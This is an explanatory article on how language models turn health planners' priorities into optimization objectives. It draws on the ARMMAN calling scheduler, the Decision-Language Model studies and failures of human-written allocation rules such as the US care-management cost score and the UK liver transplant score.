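# Checking that an AI-written objective matches what health planners meant

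## How a planner's priority becomes a formula

Health programmes rarely have enough of a service for everyone who could use it. A charity may have a few hundred health-worker phone calls to make each week and many thousands of mothers who might benefit from one. A health ministry can upgrade only a limited number of rural clinics in a year. In some programmes, a planner sets the priorities for who comes first. An optimizer, a computer program that searches for the best use of the scarce resource, then produces a list of who gets it, called the allocation.

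An optimizer needs a formula, but planners state their priorities in sentences such as "prioritize low-income and older mothers". A specialist used to write the formula, simulate it, check who got served, adjust it, and start again whenever the programme's goals changed. Since 2024, researchers have been using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for this work. A formula from a language model can run without error and still encode something the planner did not mean, and the optimizer cannot detect the mismatch. The mismatch matters when it changes, or could change, who gets help.

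### The parts of an allocation problem

An objective is the formula that an optimizer maximizes or minimizes. A constraint is a rule that every allocation must satisfy. For a calling programme, "get as many women as possible listening" is an objective, and "make no more than 100 calls a week" is a constraint called a budget. An optimizer will give up some of one thing in the objective to get more of another, but it will never break a constraint. So "count each low-income woman double" and "keep 40 calls for low-income women" are different instructions, even though a planner might use the same sentence for both.

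The task is harder when a programme must make a new decision every week. ARMMAN, an Indian charity for maternal and child health, sends pregnant women and new mothers recorded voice messages of a minute or two, timed to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers phone some women themselves to keep them in the programme, but there are far more women than they can call. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, the scheduler that picks which women to phone.

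SAHELI treats the problem as a restless bandit, a model named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of one-armed bandits and can pull only a few levers at a time, and the bandits are restless because they keep changing whether or not anyone pulls them. Each woman is an arm, and a call is a pull. In any week she is either engaged, which ARMMAN defines as listening to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, or not engaged. The scheduler either calls her or doesn't. Four transition probabilities give her chance of being engaged next week from each state, with and without a call. For example, a woman who has stopped listening might have a 0.2 chance of coming back without a call and a 0.5 chance with one. SAHELI estimates these probabilities from past listening records and registration details such as age, education and income.

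The objective in such a model is a reward function, which scores each woman's state each week. The scheduler tries to maximise the total score over time. SAHELI's reward function is R(s) = s, where the state s is 1 if a woman is engaged and 0 if she is not, so every woman counts the same. To favour older women, one could write R = s × (1 + older), where "older" is 1 for an older woman and 0 for anyone else. An engaged older woman then earns 2 points a week instead of 1.

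Computing the best schedule for thousands of women is impractical, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. A woman's Whittle index is the smallest hypothetical subsidy, paid to the programme for each week it doesn't call her, that would make not calling her as good as calling her. The more a call would achieve, the higher her index. Every week the scheduler ranks the women by index and calls from the top of the list until no calls are left.

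Suppose two women have both stopped listening, and each has the chances above of listening again next week, 0.2 without a call and 0.5 with one. Once listening, the first continues from week to week with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, whether or not she is called. A call raises each woman's chance of listening next week by 0.3, but the first is likely to keep listening for longer. If each later week counts for nine-tenths of the one before, being engaged rather than not is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), about 2.70 points, for the first woman and 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.1), about 1.10 points, for the second. The 0.7 and 0.1 are the differences between each woman's chance of staying engaged and her 0.2 chance of returning without a call. Multiplying each value by the 0.3 that a call adds, and by 0.9 because the benefit arrives a week later, gives indices of 0.73 and 0.30, so the first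 woman gets the call.

The index also scales with the reward, so doubling the points for a woman's engagement doubles her index. This is how a change to the reward function moves women up or down the phone list.

SAHELI went live in April 2022 and has reached more than 350,000 mothers. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, the restless bandit cut the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. Phoning women in rotation cut it by 5%, which was not statistically significant. Listening is a measurable proxy for health, which is what the charity cares about. In a later trial, interviewers asked new mothers about their habits. Women picked by a refined version of the scheduler and phoned by health workers scored 0.31 on taking calcium tablets, against 0.24 for matching women who got no call. The difference for iron tablets was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.10), though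 Verma and colleagues count it among their significant results.

### The Decision-Language Model

In SAHELI the reward function stays fixed, while ARMMAN's priorities change, for instance when the programme enters a new region and planners want to reach a disadvantaged group there. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first proposed using a planner's sentence to change the reward function of a restless bandit. They built the system with ARMMAN, using anonymized records of 7,668 mothers from a seven-week study in 2022, and tested it on 16 prompts, entirely in simulation.

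The only human input the method requires is a sentence typed by the planner. One of the 16 prompts reads "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The system puts this sentence into a longer message to the language model (Gemini Pro, a Google model now several generations old). The message lists numbered yes-or-no features for each woman, covering her age band, languages, schooling, who owns the phone, preferred calling time, the organization that registered her, and income bracket. The records have 43 features, and the team kept the seven sensitive ones out of the prompts. The message also tells the model to write the reward as a single line of Python code and explain in words how it serves the goal. The reward has to stay positive and rise when a woman's state improves.

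The AI returns two candidate reward functions per round. For the prompt about the oldest women, one candidate was 3 × state + 4 × state × (aged 31 or over), and another was 0.1 × state + 2 × state × (aged 41 or over). Both are reasonable readings of "oldest", but their age cutoffs differ by ten years.

For each candidate, the system then trains a calling policy by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method used here in place of the Whittle index, and runs the policy on simulated women whose transition probabilities come from the ARMMAN data. It then writes an outcome summary giving the percentage of all engaged weeks that came from each age group, income bracket, level of schooling, and so on. In the run above, women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.17% of the engaged weeks under the first candidate and 31.65% under the second.

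Finally, the language model receives the original sentence, the candidate formulas and their summaries, and picks the formula that best matches the sentence. Here it picked the second candidate. The chosen formula goes into the prompt for another round of candidates, and after two rounds the system keeps the last one chosen.

The summary in this loop gives shares of engagement, so a large group can look well served just because it is large. Each trait has its own table, so the summary doesn't show results for combinations of traits, such as women who are both older and poor. The same language model also writes the formulas and judges them. If it misreads the sentence when writing, nothing in the loop stops it from repeating the mistake when choosing.

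To score the results, Behari and colleagues wrote a reference formula by hand for each prompt and hid it from the model. On a scale where random calling scores 0 and the reference scores 1, the system averaged 0.93. The system is meant only for extra calls on top of the ordinary service, and every woman in the programme can still ask for a call. Behari and colleagues also expect health experts to watch the outcome summaries and step in.

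### What researchers have built since

The first follow-up, *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024), took the final choice away from the language model. The model generates candidate formulas, and an explicit rule selected by the user picks the winner, so the choice between competing groups is visible. The study simulated 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a later demonstration tool that lets health workers type a preference and see how the resulting formula shifts outcomes between demographic groups, again on simulated data.

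In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) keep an organization's existing reward and have the language model write only a term to add to it. They worry that a new formula would discard an objective the organization may have spent years refining. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) train a small open model to write reward functions, because charities often cannot send sensitive data to a large commercial model.

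Ethiopia's health ministry is upgrading rural health posts. To choose which ones, *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method with no reward function. A language model reads expert advice and proposes how many upgrades each district should get, and a conventional algorithm then picks the sites that put the most people within a two-hour walk. Planners can set two parameters, α and β, which guarantee at least 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible coverage. That is 63% when both are 1. When α is 0, as in the paper's main comparison, the guaranteed share is zero, although actual coverage may still be good. A language model also wrote the "expert advice" and the function that scored how well each plan followed it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the method would handle a real official's advice.

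None of these papers reports a programme that has used the language-model part with real people. The April 2026 account of SAHELI lists steering by language model among the research that grew out of the project. The literature is also narrow, because Milind Tambe of Harvard co-authored every paper named so far.

### One sentence, three formulas

In a small invented example, a programme serves 1,000 women and can make 100 calls, and its planner says "prioritize low-income and older mothers". The women fall into four groups, each with its own gain per call, which is how much a call raises a woman's chance of being engaged. A gain of 0.10 means that ten calls add one engaged woman on average.

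The optimizer gives each woman a score, her weight in the objective times her gain, and works down from the highest score until the calls are gone. This is the Whittle ranking in miniature, with one call per woman and a single round. Everything depends on the weights, and here are three ways to set them:

- Equal weights, R = s. This is the programme before the planner has said anything.
- Weight 1 plus 1 per trait, R = s × (1 + low-income + older). The word "and" joins two lists, and a woman on both lists counts for more.
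- Weight 5 for women with both traits and 1 for the rest, R = s × (1 + 4 × low-income × older). Now "and" means that a woman has to be low-income and older at once.

| Group | Women | Gain per call | Equal weights: score, calls | 1 plus 1 per trait: score, calls | 5 for both traits: score, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 50 | 0.10 | 0.10, none | 0.30, none | 0.50, 50 calls |
| Low-income only | 350 | 0.15 | 0.15, none | 0.30, none | 0.15, none |
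| Older only | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20, none | 0.40, 100 calls | 0.20, none |
| Neither | 500 | 0.30 | 0.30, 100 calls | 0.30, none | 0.30, 50 calls |
| Extra women engaged | | | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Equal weights send every call to women who are neither poor nor older, because a call helps them most. The second formula sends every call to women who are older and not poor. The third sends 50 calls to the women who are both poor and older, and the other 50 to women who are neither. The second and third formulas are both defensible readings of the planner's sentence. Each yields 20 extra engaged women, ten fewer than equal weights. But no woman gets a call under both, a difference that comparing only the totals would miss.

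With these numbers, a call is least useful to the women the planner wants to favour. This case is awkward but realistic. Verma and colleagues warn in *Balancing Act* that a planner may ask to prioritize a group that benefits little from the resource, and that the programme's total can then drop sharply.

### Where the meaning gets lost

Errors can occur at three points between what the planner intends and the phone list, and it helps to distinguish them because their remedies differ.

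The statement of priorities, the sentence a planner says or types, is nearly always less detailed than what the planner has in mind. "Prioritize low-income and older mothers" doesn't specify how low the income, how old the mothers, how strongly to prioritize them, whether one trait is enough, or who may lose calls as a result. Xiong and Tambe treat preferences in this field as typically high-level or underspecified, with no exact target behind them. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that advisers may struggle to turn their own views into coherent recommendations, in which case there is no complete intention to put into words.

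When a planner leaves a trade-off unstated, the model fills it in. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reports that in experiments on emergency triage, capable models all ranked patients well. One deployed tool still behaved unsafely, in large part because of the trade-off it applied when nobody had specified one, and these default trade-offs varied between models. The paper recommends stating in ordinary language how much each kind of error should count. Triage is a different task from writing an objective, but the recommendation applies to both.

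When the language model turns a planner's words into a formula, it fills any remaining gaps, and if it doesn't tell the planner, the result is a silent assumption. The two readings of "and" above follow two formulas that Verma and colleagues give in *Balancing Act* for a single two-group prompt, one multiplying the traits and the other adding them. The strength of a priority can be just as ambiguous. For a prompt that wanted to "slightly focus" on the oldest women, the reference formula that Behari and colleagues wrote by hand gives 2.1 points a week for an engaged woman in the oldest band and 0.1 for anyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One formula from their system made the ratio 1.2 to 1. That is closer to the ordinary meaning of "slightly", but they used the hand-written formula as the standard.

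Even plain category words can be ambiguous. When Kim and colleagues gave their models the task "Prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", one of the resulting formulas also awarded points for little schooling and low income. They note that a model can interpret "young" indirectly through those traits, and that "midday" might or might not include a calling slot that starts at 10:30 a.m.

**From formula to allocation.** A formula can fairly represent the planner's sentence and still produce a phone list the planner would reject, because the list depends on gains, group sizes and the budget as well as the weights. In the invented programme, the second formula gives women with both traits the highest weight, 3 against 1 for women with neither, yet they get no calls. Low-income women, at weight 2, get none either. Under the third formula, the allocation changes abruptly when the weight for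 women with both traits passes 3. Below 3, all 100 calls go to women with neither trait, and just above it, half of those calls move to other women. Nobody would see that by reading the code. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that a reward function can be judged only by the policy it leads to.

This stage can also produce side effects, which are changes for people the planner never mentioned. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues ran the Decision-Language Model on a prompt to prioritize women with low incomes. Engagement rose among the poorest women and fell among highly educated women, although the prompt did not mention education. Income and education tend to go together, so a formula based on income also changed engagement by education level.

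A formula can look like a preference for older women without changing who gets called. Suppose a model writes R = s + 3 × older instead of R = s × (1 + 3 × older). This adds 3 points to an older woman's reward every week, whether or not she listens. A call can't change her age, so the bonus is the same with or without one. It cancels out of the comparison, and her Whittle index doesn't change. The reward function examples that Kim and colleagues print have this additive form. If the code matched the printed version, those bonuses had no influence on who got a call. The Decision-Language Model's prompt requires reward to rise with a woman's state, but that rule wouldn't catch the error, because s + 3 × older also rises with s.

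## Documented failures of health allocation rules written by people

Competent staff with defensible aims wrote the five allocation rules below, without help from a language model. The rules are worth studying because they went into service, and researchers, patients and reporters have since worked out who lost, how long the problem lasted and what it took to change the formula. The experiments with objectives written by language models have stayed in simulation, so nobody has observed how a mismatch in one affects patients over years. These five cases can't be used to estimate how often a language model would make the same mistakes.

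### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to score every patient, on the assumption that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The stated priority is need, but a typical tool predicts how much each patient will cost over the coming year.

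In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used score at a large academic hospital. They had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th.

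Among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, who had the same claim on a place, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The score did not use race, but the health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely reasons, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending will therefore understate how ill Black patients are. The score did predict spending well. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the score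 would have passed a test against spending, the quantity it was built to predict.

Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, class this as label bias, meaning that the quantity a model learns to predict mismeasures the quantity that matters. They also warn that unequal selection rates are weak evidence of bias on their own, because groups can differ in real need, and that forcing the rates to be equal can harm people in every group. By that standard, the evidence against the cost score is the gap in illness between patients with equal scores, since the low share of Black patients in the programme would not have been enough.

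To see how much the choice of proxy mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new scores on the same patients by the same method, again leaving out race. The scores differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The table describes the patients each score placed at or above the 97th percentile.

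| What the score predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing cost with illness as the prediction target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients ranked highest. The three sets of predictions were highly correlated, and each target seems reasonable. But a scarce service goes to the people ranked highest, and those people differed between the three sets.

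The paper's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different simulation. In it, the team replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This compared patients on their actual illnesses during the year, which are not known when a score is calculated. The simulation measures the size of the gap, and the 26.7% is closer to what a replacement score could achieve.

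Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but they barely made up for the formula's mistake. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. A random draw among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each level of the score would have produced 26.9%. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to rely on case-by-case review after the optimizer has run, because the reviewers start from a ranking that already contains the mistake.

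There was a case for using cost because the programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills might offer the largest savings. Cost was also the industry's standard, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools on how well they predicted spending. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that care management works mostly by preventing medical crises and raises some other spending, such as on primary care and help at home. Even a buyer who cared only about money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs, and switching to that target alone raises the Black share to 21%.

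The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An experimental index that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. In 2019 the company and the researchers were working towards a new version of the product.

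Comparing illness among patients with equal scores would have caught the problem before launch. This requires only medical records linked to the scores and an illness measure that the formula doesn't already predict. That measure may also be flawed, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Coots and colleagues caution that labels built on diagnoses can understate risk in groups with less access to care. The laboratory results help because they add information about severity to the count of diagnoses.

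The US government made a similar substitution in 2020 when it gave coronavirus relief to hospitals and other health providers. Congress had created the relief fund to cover providers' coronavirus expenses and lost revenue, but the health department distributed the first $50 billion roughly in proportion to past revenue. Private insurers pay more for the same treatment than Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes for older and poorer people, so hospitals with many privately insured patients earn more per bed. KFF, a health-policy research organization, calculated in May 2020 that the hospitals most reliant on private insurance had received more than twice as much per bed as the least reliant. Later that year, Kakani, Chandra, Mullainathan and Obermeyer reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that counties with large Black populations had greater health and financial needs than other counties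 that received the same funding.

The defence of the formula was that it was fast. Hospitals were losing money every week, and the government already had revenue figures. Past revenue is also a fair basis for estimating lost revenue, which was half of what the law required, but a poor one for estimating the cost of treating Covid patients. The department later made separate payments to hard-hit, rural and safety-net hospitals. This compensated some of the hospitals that had lost out, but it left the original formula unchanged. Calculating the planned payments per bed and per Covid admission would have taken an afternoon and exposed the pattern before any money was paid.

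### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford used a formula to set the order in which it would vaccinate thousands of medical workers. People had written the formula as a fixed set of rules, with inputs for age, job and public health guidance. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) reports that administrators and other employees working from home came near the front. Only seven of Stanford's 1,300 medical residents, the doctors in training who were seeing Covid patients every day, made the list.

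Stanford did not answer the reporters' questions about what had gone wrong, so the explanation is a reconstruction by outside experts and a Stanford doctor. They think the formula gave age a lot of weight and used each job's normal exposure to infection, without checking who was near patients during the pandemic. Ross and Brodwin give the example of a 68-year-old senior clinician who usually works on the wards but is now seeing patients remotely. Such a formula would rate this clinician as high risk for both age and occupation, despite almost no chance of catching the virus at work. It would rate the residents as low risk even though they were much more likely to catch it there.

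The priority "protect our staff" leaves open whether to prevent as many deaths as possible or as many infections as possible. Jeffrey Bien, a cancer fellow at Stanford, pointed out that these goals call for different formulas. The ranking looks like an attempt to prevent deaths, but it is poor even for that purpose. A person's risk of dying from an infection at work is the chance of catching it multiplied by the chance of dying from it. If the chance of catching it is close to zero, so is the risk of dying, however old the person is. A formula that adds points for age to points for exposure doesn't work this way, because an older worker at home keeps all the age points. Whether Stanford's formula added or multiplied, it produced the kind of list that adding would.

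Administrators at first blamed the algorithm. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of bioinformatics, said more accurately that well-meaning people had wanted to base their decisions on data and had made an honest mistake. Stanford quickly revised the plan to prioritize residents and other frontline staff, and set up a committee to represent the different groups of workers.

People noticed this mismatch almost immediately, whereas the care-management score was in use across the country before outsiders documented its bias. One likely reason is that hospital staff know what their colleagues do and can find out who has an appointment, while a patient who misses a place in a care programme usually doesn't know that a score exists.

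Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, said the developers could have checked the tool with one email asking staff to enter their job, age and level of training, then looked at who ranked highest. Beam suspects that they skipped this check because the rules were so simple that they thought understanding every input meant knowing the output. People who write a one-line reward function may be tempted to make the same assumption.

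### Five years of a transplanted liver

The British case is the best documented of the five and the hardest to judge. In March 2018 the UK began offering most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients on a single national list. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a page by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system, lists more life-years gained from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list as the expected results.

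Those are two priorities, and they can point to different people. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the designers considered three goals. An allocation by need gives the liver to the sickest patient, an allocation by utility gives it to whoever would live longest afterwards, and an allocation by benefit gives it to whoever would gain the most time. They chose benefit. The resulting formula is the Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to make two predictions:

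Score = predicted days alive with this liver − predicted days alive without a transplant

Both predictions stop after five years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues say the designers chose this limit for convenience, because they had only five years of follow-up data readily available.

Two invented patients illustrate the consequences. A 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 35 years with one. A 62-year-old would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 15 years with one. Over a lifetime, the transplant would add 32.6 years for the younger patient and 14.3 for the older. If only the first five years count, each patient lives all five with a transplant, so the gains shrink to 2.6 and 4.3 years and the liver goes to the older patient. The older patient still comes first if ten years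 count, with a gain of 9.3 years against 7.6. The younger patient comes first only if more than 16.7 years count.

Real predictions are probabilistic and less tidy, but they follow the same pattern. Researchers ran the score on records from the Scottish transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. For patients aged 60 or over, the median predicted survival was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For patients aged 25 to 49, the figures were 861 and 1,573 days. The two age groups were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease, yet the median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

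Nearly all of that difference comes from the prediction without a transplant. About 85% of patients survive five years with a transplant, so almost everyone's prediction with one is close to four and a half years. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need. The designers had chosen to prioritize benefit over need, but the time limit reversed much of that choice.

Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that told the scheme's designers in 2015, three years before launch, that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain, but the cap stayed. The problem got wider attention only in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* told the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had discovered the score by accident. She found that doctors could not override it and that patients could not appeal. The health service repeatedly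 told her that the calculation would be too hard to understand. She eventually used a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and colleagues to see how different values changed the score.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were. The Scottish modelling supports a somewhat weaker claim, that many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach a score likely to bring an offer, while some older patients could reach that score without being ill enough to qualify for the waiting list.

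**Cancer patients.** The score had another fault, unrelated to the five-year limit. Its designers had fitted separate survival models to patients with and without liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that if two patients were otherwise identical, the score predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and for the first three years the scheme rarely allocated livers to cancer patients.

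A technical paper by NHS Blood and Transplant suggests how this could happen. Each set of models starts from a reference patient, who is a 57-year-old man with a bilirubin level of 22 for cancer and a 51-year-old man with a level of 62 for other liver disease. Bilirubin builds up in the blood as the liver fails, so the cancer models started from someone whose liver was working much better. Each set could fit its own patients well and still produce nonsensical rankings when the scheme compared the two groups. Reading the coefficients would not reveal this, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that one has to put simulated patients through both sets of models.

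One defence of the score is that young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Raj and co-authors made this argument in *The Lancet*, according to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues. It is a good reason to make some cancer patients wait, but it doesn't explain why a patient with cancer should have a longer predicted survival than an otherwise identical patient without it.

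The broader defence of the scheme is that fewer people died waiting. Before the launch, designers simulated allocation by need, utility and benefit. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, the benefit rule reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years. In the first two years of real use, deaths on the list fell significantly, and survival after transplant was no worse. Allocation shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the list evened out across age groups. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saved more lives than its predecessor.

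Later figures are less favourable, with clear improvement in some years and none in others. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The share was 10% to 11% in each yearly group before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, although the pandemic disrupted some of those years. The scheme introduced the score and replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time, so nobody can attribute the whole improvement to the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing accounts for part of it.

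A drop in deaths on the list is also evidence for only one of the two stated priorities. A score that mainly measures need should reduce those deaths, but five-year data cannot show whether it gains more years of life than the alternatives. A planner who cares most about deaths on the list could be satisfied with the Scottish figures, but they should alarm one who wants the most life-years and reads "transplant benefit" in the ordinary way.

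The scheme's managers have revised the score twice. In October 2022 they updated its estimates and starting points, partly to correct how the score treated cancer patients. In May 2023 they set the term for being in hospital to zero, although it was statistically significant. Neither revision removed the five-year limit.

A formal review followed. Seven patient organizations, including PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, responded jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked for an independent check of the calculation, a reassessment of the age weighting, more emphasis on years gained beyond five, and consideration of patients' quality of life while on the list. They also asked whether the 2022 correction for cancer patients had worked in the two and a half years since it took effect. The review committee presented draft recommendations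 to patients in September 2025.

Around the end of 2025, ten years after the first warning about the cap, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* announced that the committee had finished its work and that the changes would now be implemented. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter about the cancer fault, is one of the two people in charge of implementing them. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* endorses the recommendations that address the disadvantage its patients face.

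Two simple tests would have found both faults before launch. The first is to change only a patient's age or cancer diagnosis and check whether the score moves in a direction a doctor can defend. The second is to rank the same waiting list with horizons of five, ten and twenty years, and report who receives livers by age as well as the total years gained.

### Blood type in the US lung score

By contrast, the people who designed American lung allocation did much of what critics of the liver score want. Before a new score took effect in March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant policy, ran a public priority-setting exercise. Patients, clinicians and others compared the goals of allocation two at a time, saying which mattered more and by how much. The network's lung committee considered weights derived from these answers by a standard technique,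 the analytic hierarchy process, alongside simulations of the waiting list.

The committee settled on a 100-point scale. A patient can get up to 25 points for urgency and up to 25 for expected survival after the transplant. Children get 20 points, and people who have been living organ donors get 5. Patients whose biology makes a match hard to find get up to 15, and up to 10 more depend on how easily the lungs can reach the patient.

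Blood type was one of the biological traits, worth at most 5 points. People with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules protected type O patients by offering lungs, within each distance band, first to patients with the donor's own blood type and only then to other compatible patients. The new score ranked everyone together and replaced that priority with the blood-type points. If a type A patient led a type O patient by four points on everything else and blood type narrowed the gap by only three, the type O lungs went to the type A patient, who could also have used lungs from a type A donor.

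Monitoring showed that type O patients were losing access to transplants. In September 2023, a little over six months after launch, the network changed the blood-type points in their favour.

The public exercise may have captured how much each goal mattered to people, but it didn't measure how many points it would take to replace a rule that used to come first. Finding that number requires running the ranking with several values for the blood-type points and comparing each group's access with its access under the old rules. In the score's favour, the network could fix the problem quickly by adjusting one component and leaving the rest of the formula alone, and it was monitoring closely enough to know that it should.

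### Recurring faults

Four types of fault account for most of what went wrong in these cases.

The wrong proxies came from data that was readily available. Insurers had records of cost, and the US health department had records of revenue. Both proxies tracked the intended measure fairly well across the whole population but were wrong for particular groups, so a high overall correlation was misleading. The most direct way to expose this fault is to compare people or hospitals with equal scores on an independent measure of need.

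A truncated horizon is harder to spot because the formula measures the right thing but stops too soon. The liver score counted days of life, as a benefit score should, so reviewing its list of inputs would not have revealed the problem. Only a longer horizon changes the ranking, and as the invented pair shows, a slightly longer one may not be enough.

Some groups are overlooked because the formula has no term for what sets them apart. Stanford's residents differed from their colleagues in actual exposure to Covid, but the formula apparently included only each job's usual exposure. The liver scheme accounted for one such group in advance. Patients with certain rarer conditions need a transplant for reasons that predicted survival doesn't capture, so the scheme reserves a share of livers for them and gives weight to how long they have waited. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, 491 of 4,910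 livers at the relevant stage (10%) went into this separate queue. In optimization terms, this reservation is a constraint that protects people the objective cannot rank sensibly, though it doesn't guarantee them a short wait.

The remaining fault is an untested interaction, in which each part of a formula looks sensible but the combination does not. In the lung score, blood-type points were weighed against points for urgency, and two survival models that worked separately misranked patients when the liver scheme combined them. Interactions can also come from outside the formula. When NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new rules for kidneys and pancreases on 11 September 2019, it also inadvertently introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared on the list of named candidates for each liver, and staff removed it eight days later.

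## What language models get wrong when they write objectives

People discovered the faults in human-written rules by using them. The evidence on objectives written by language models comes from experiments that compare a model's formula with one the researchers consider correct. The most detailed experiment on health priorities is the test of the Decision-Language Model by Behari and colleagues. Tests of optimization models in general are much larger but less closely related to health planning. Two recent studies examine the preferences that language models apply to a decision when nobody has specified any.

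### Good scores from wrong formulas

Behari and colleagues scored each formula by the points, R, that its simulated outcome would earn under their hand-written reference formula. They then rescaled R against two benchmarks:

Mean normalized reward = (R − R for random calling) / (R for the reference policy − R for random calling)

Each prompt had 200 runs, with 48 women drawn from ARMMAN's records in each run.

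Across the 16 prompts, the programme's fixed objective averaged 0.57, and the language model's first attempts averaged 0.87. After the rounds of comparison and revision, which the paper calls reflection, the average was 0.93. (An appendix gives the last two averages as 0.85 and 0.92.) The system reached at least 0.9 on 11 prompts.

This scale sets its zero at random calling, which is a lenient baseline. The fixed objective does not use the planner's sentence at all and still scores 0.57, because any policy that keeps many women listening will also keep some of the favoured women listening. Measured from 0.57, the final formulas close about 84% of the gap to the reference. That is still a good result, but it measures only outcomes in simulation, and a formula can score well there without expressing what the planner meant.

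The paper also reports precision, the share of features in the model's formula that also appear in the reference. After reflection, average precision was still below 0.5 on 6 of the 16 prompts. The lowest value, 0.06, was for a prompt labelled "technically challenged", which asked the model to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" and slightly favour the women affected. The average outcome score for the same prompt was 0.92.

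Here are the reference and two of the model's formulas for that prompt, where s is again a woman's state. The scores are averages over all runs of the prompt.

| Version | Formula | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1s + 2s × (husband's phone or family's phone) | 1.00 |
| Before reflection | 0.1s + 1.5s × (illiterate or husband's phone or prefers evening calls) | 0.79 |
| After reflection | 0.1s + 2s × (husband's phone and registered by an NGO, ARMMAN or a health centre) | 0.92 |

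The first attempt gives the full bonus to a woman who owns her phone but cannot read, although the programme's messages are spoken. The revised formula leaves out women who depend on a relative's phone. Its condition about registration probably does nothing, because the three kinds of organization it covers account for every engaged week in the outcome summaries that Behari and colleagues print. In effect, the formula checks only whether the husband owns the phone, although it appears to combine four features.

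Behari and colleagues suggest that such formulas can score well partly because features are correlated. Suppose the reference favours women who have no phone of their own, and 80% of the women who cannot read are in that group. A formula that favours women who cannot read would then direct most of its extra calls to women whom the reference also favours, and its score would drop only a little. But the women it misses would all be women who can read and have no phone, and a planner looking at the score would have no reason to suspect this.

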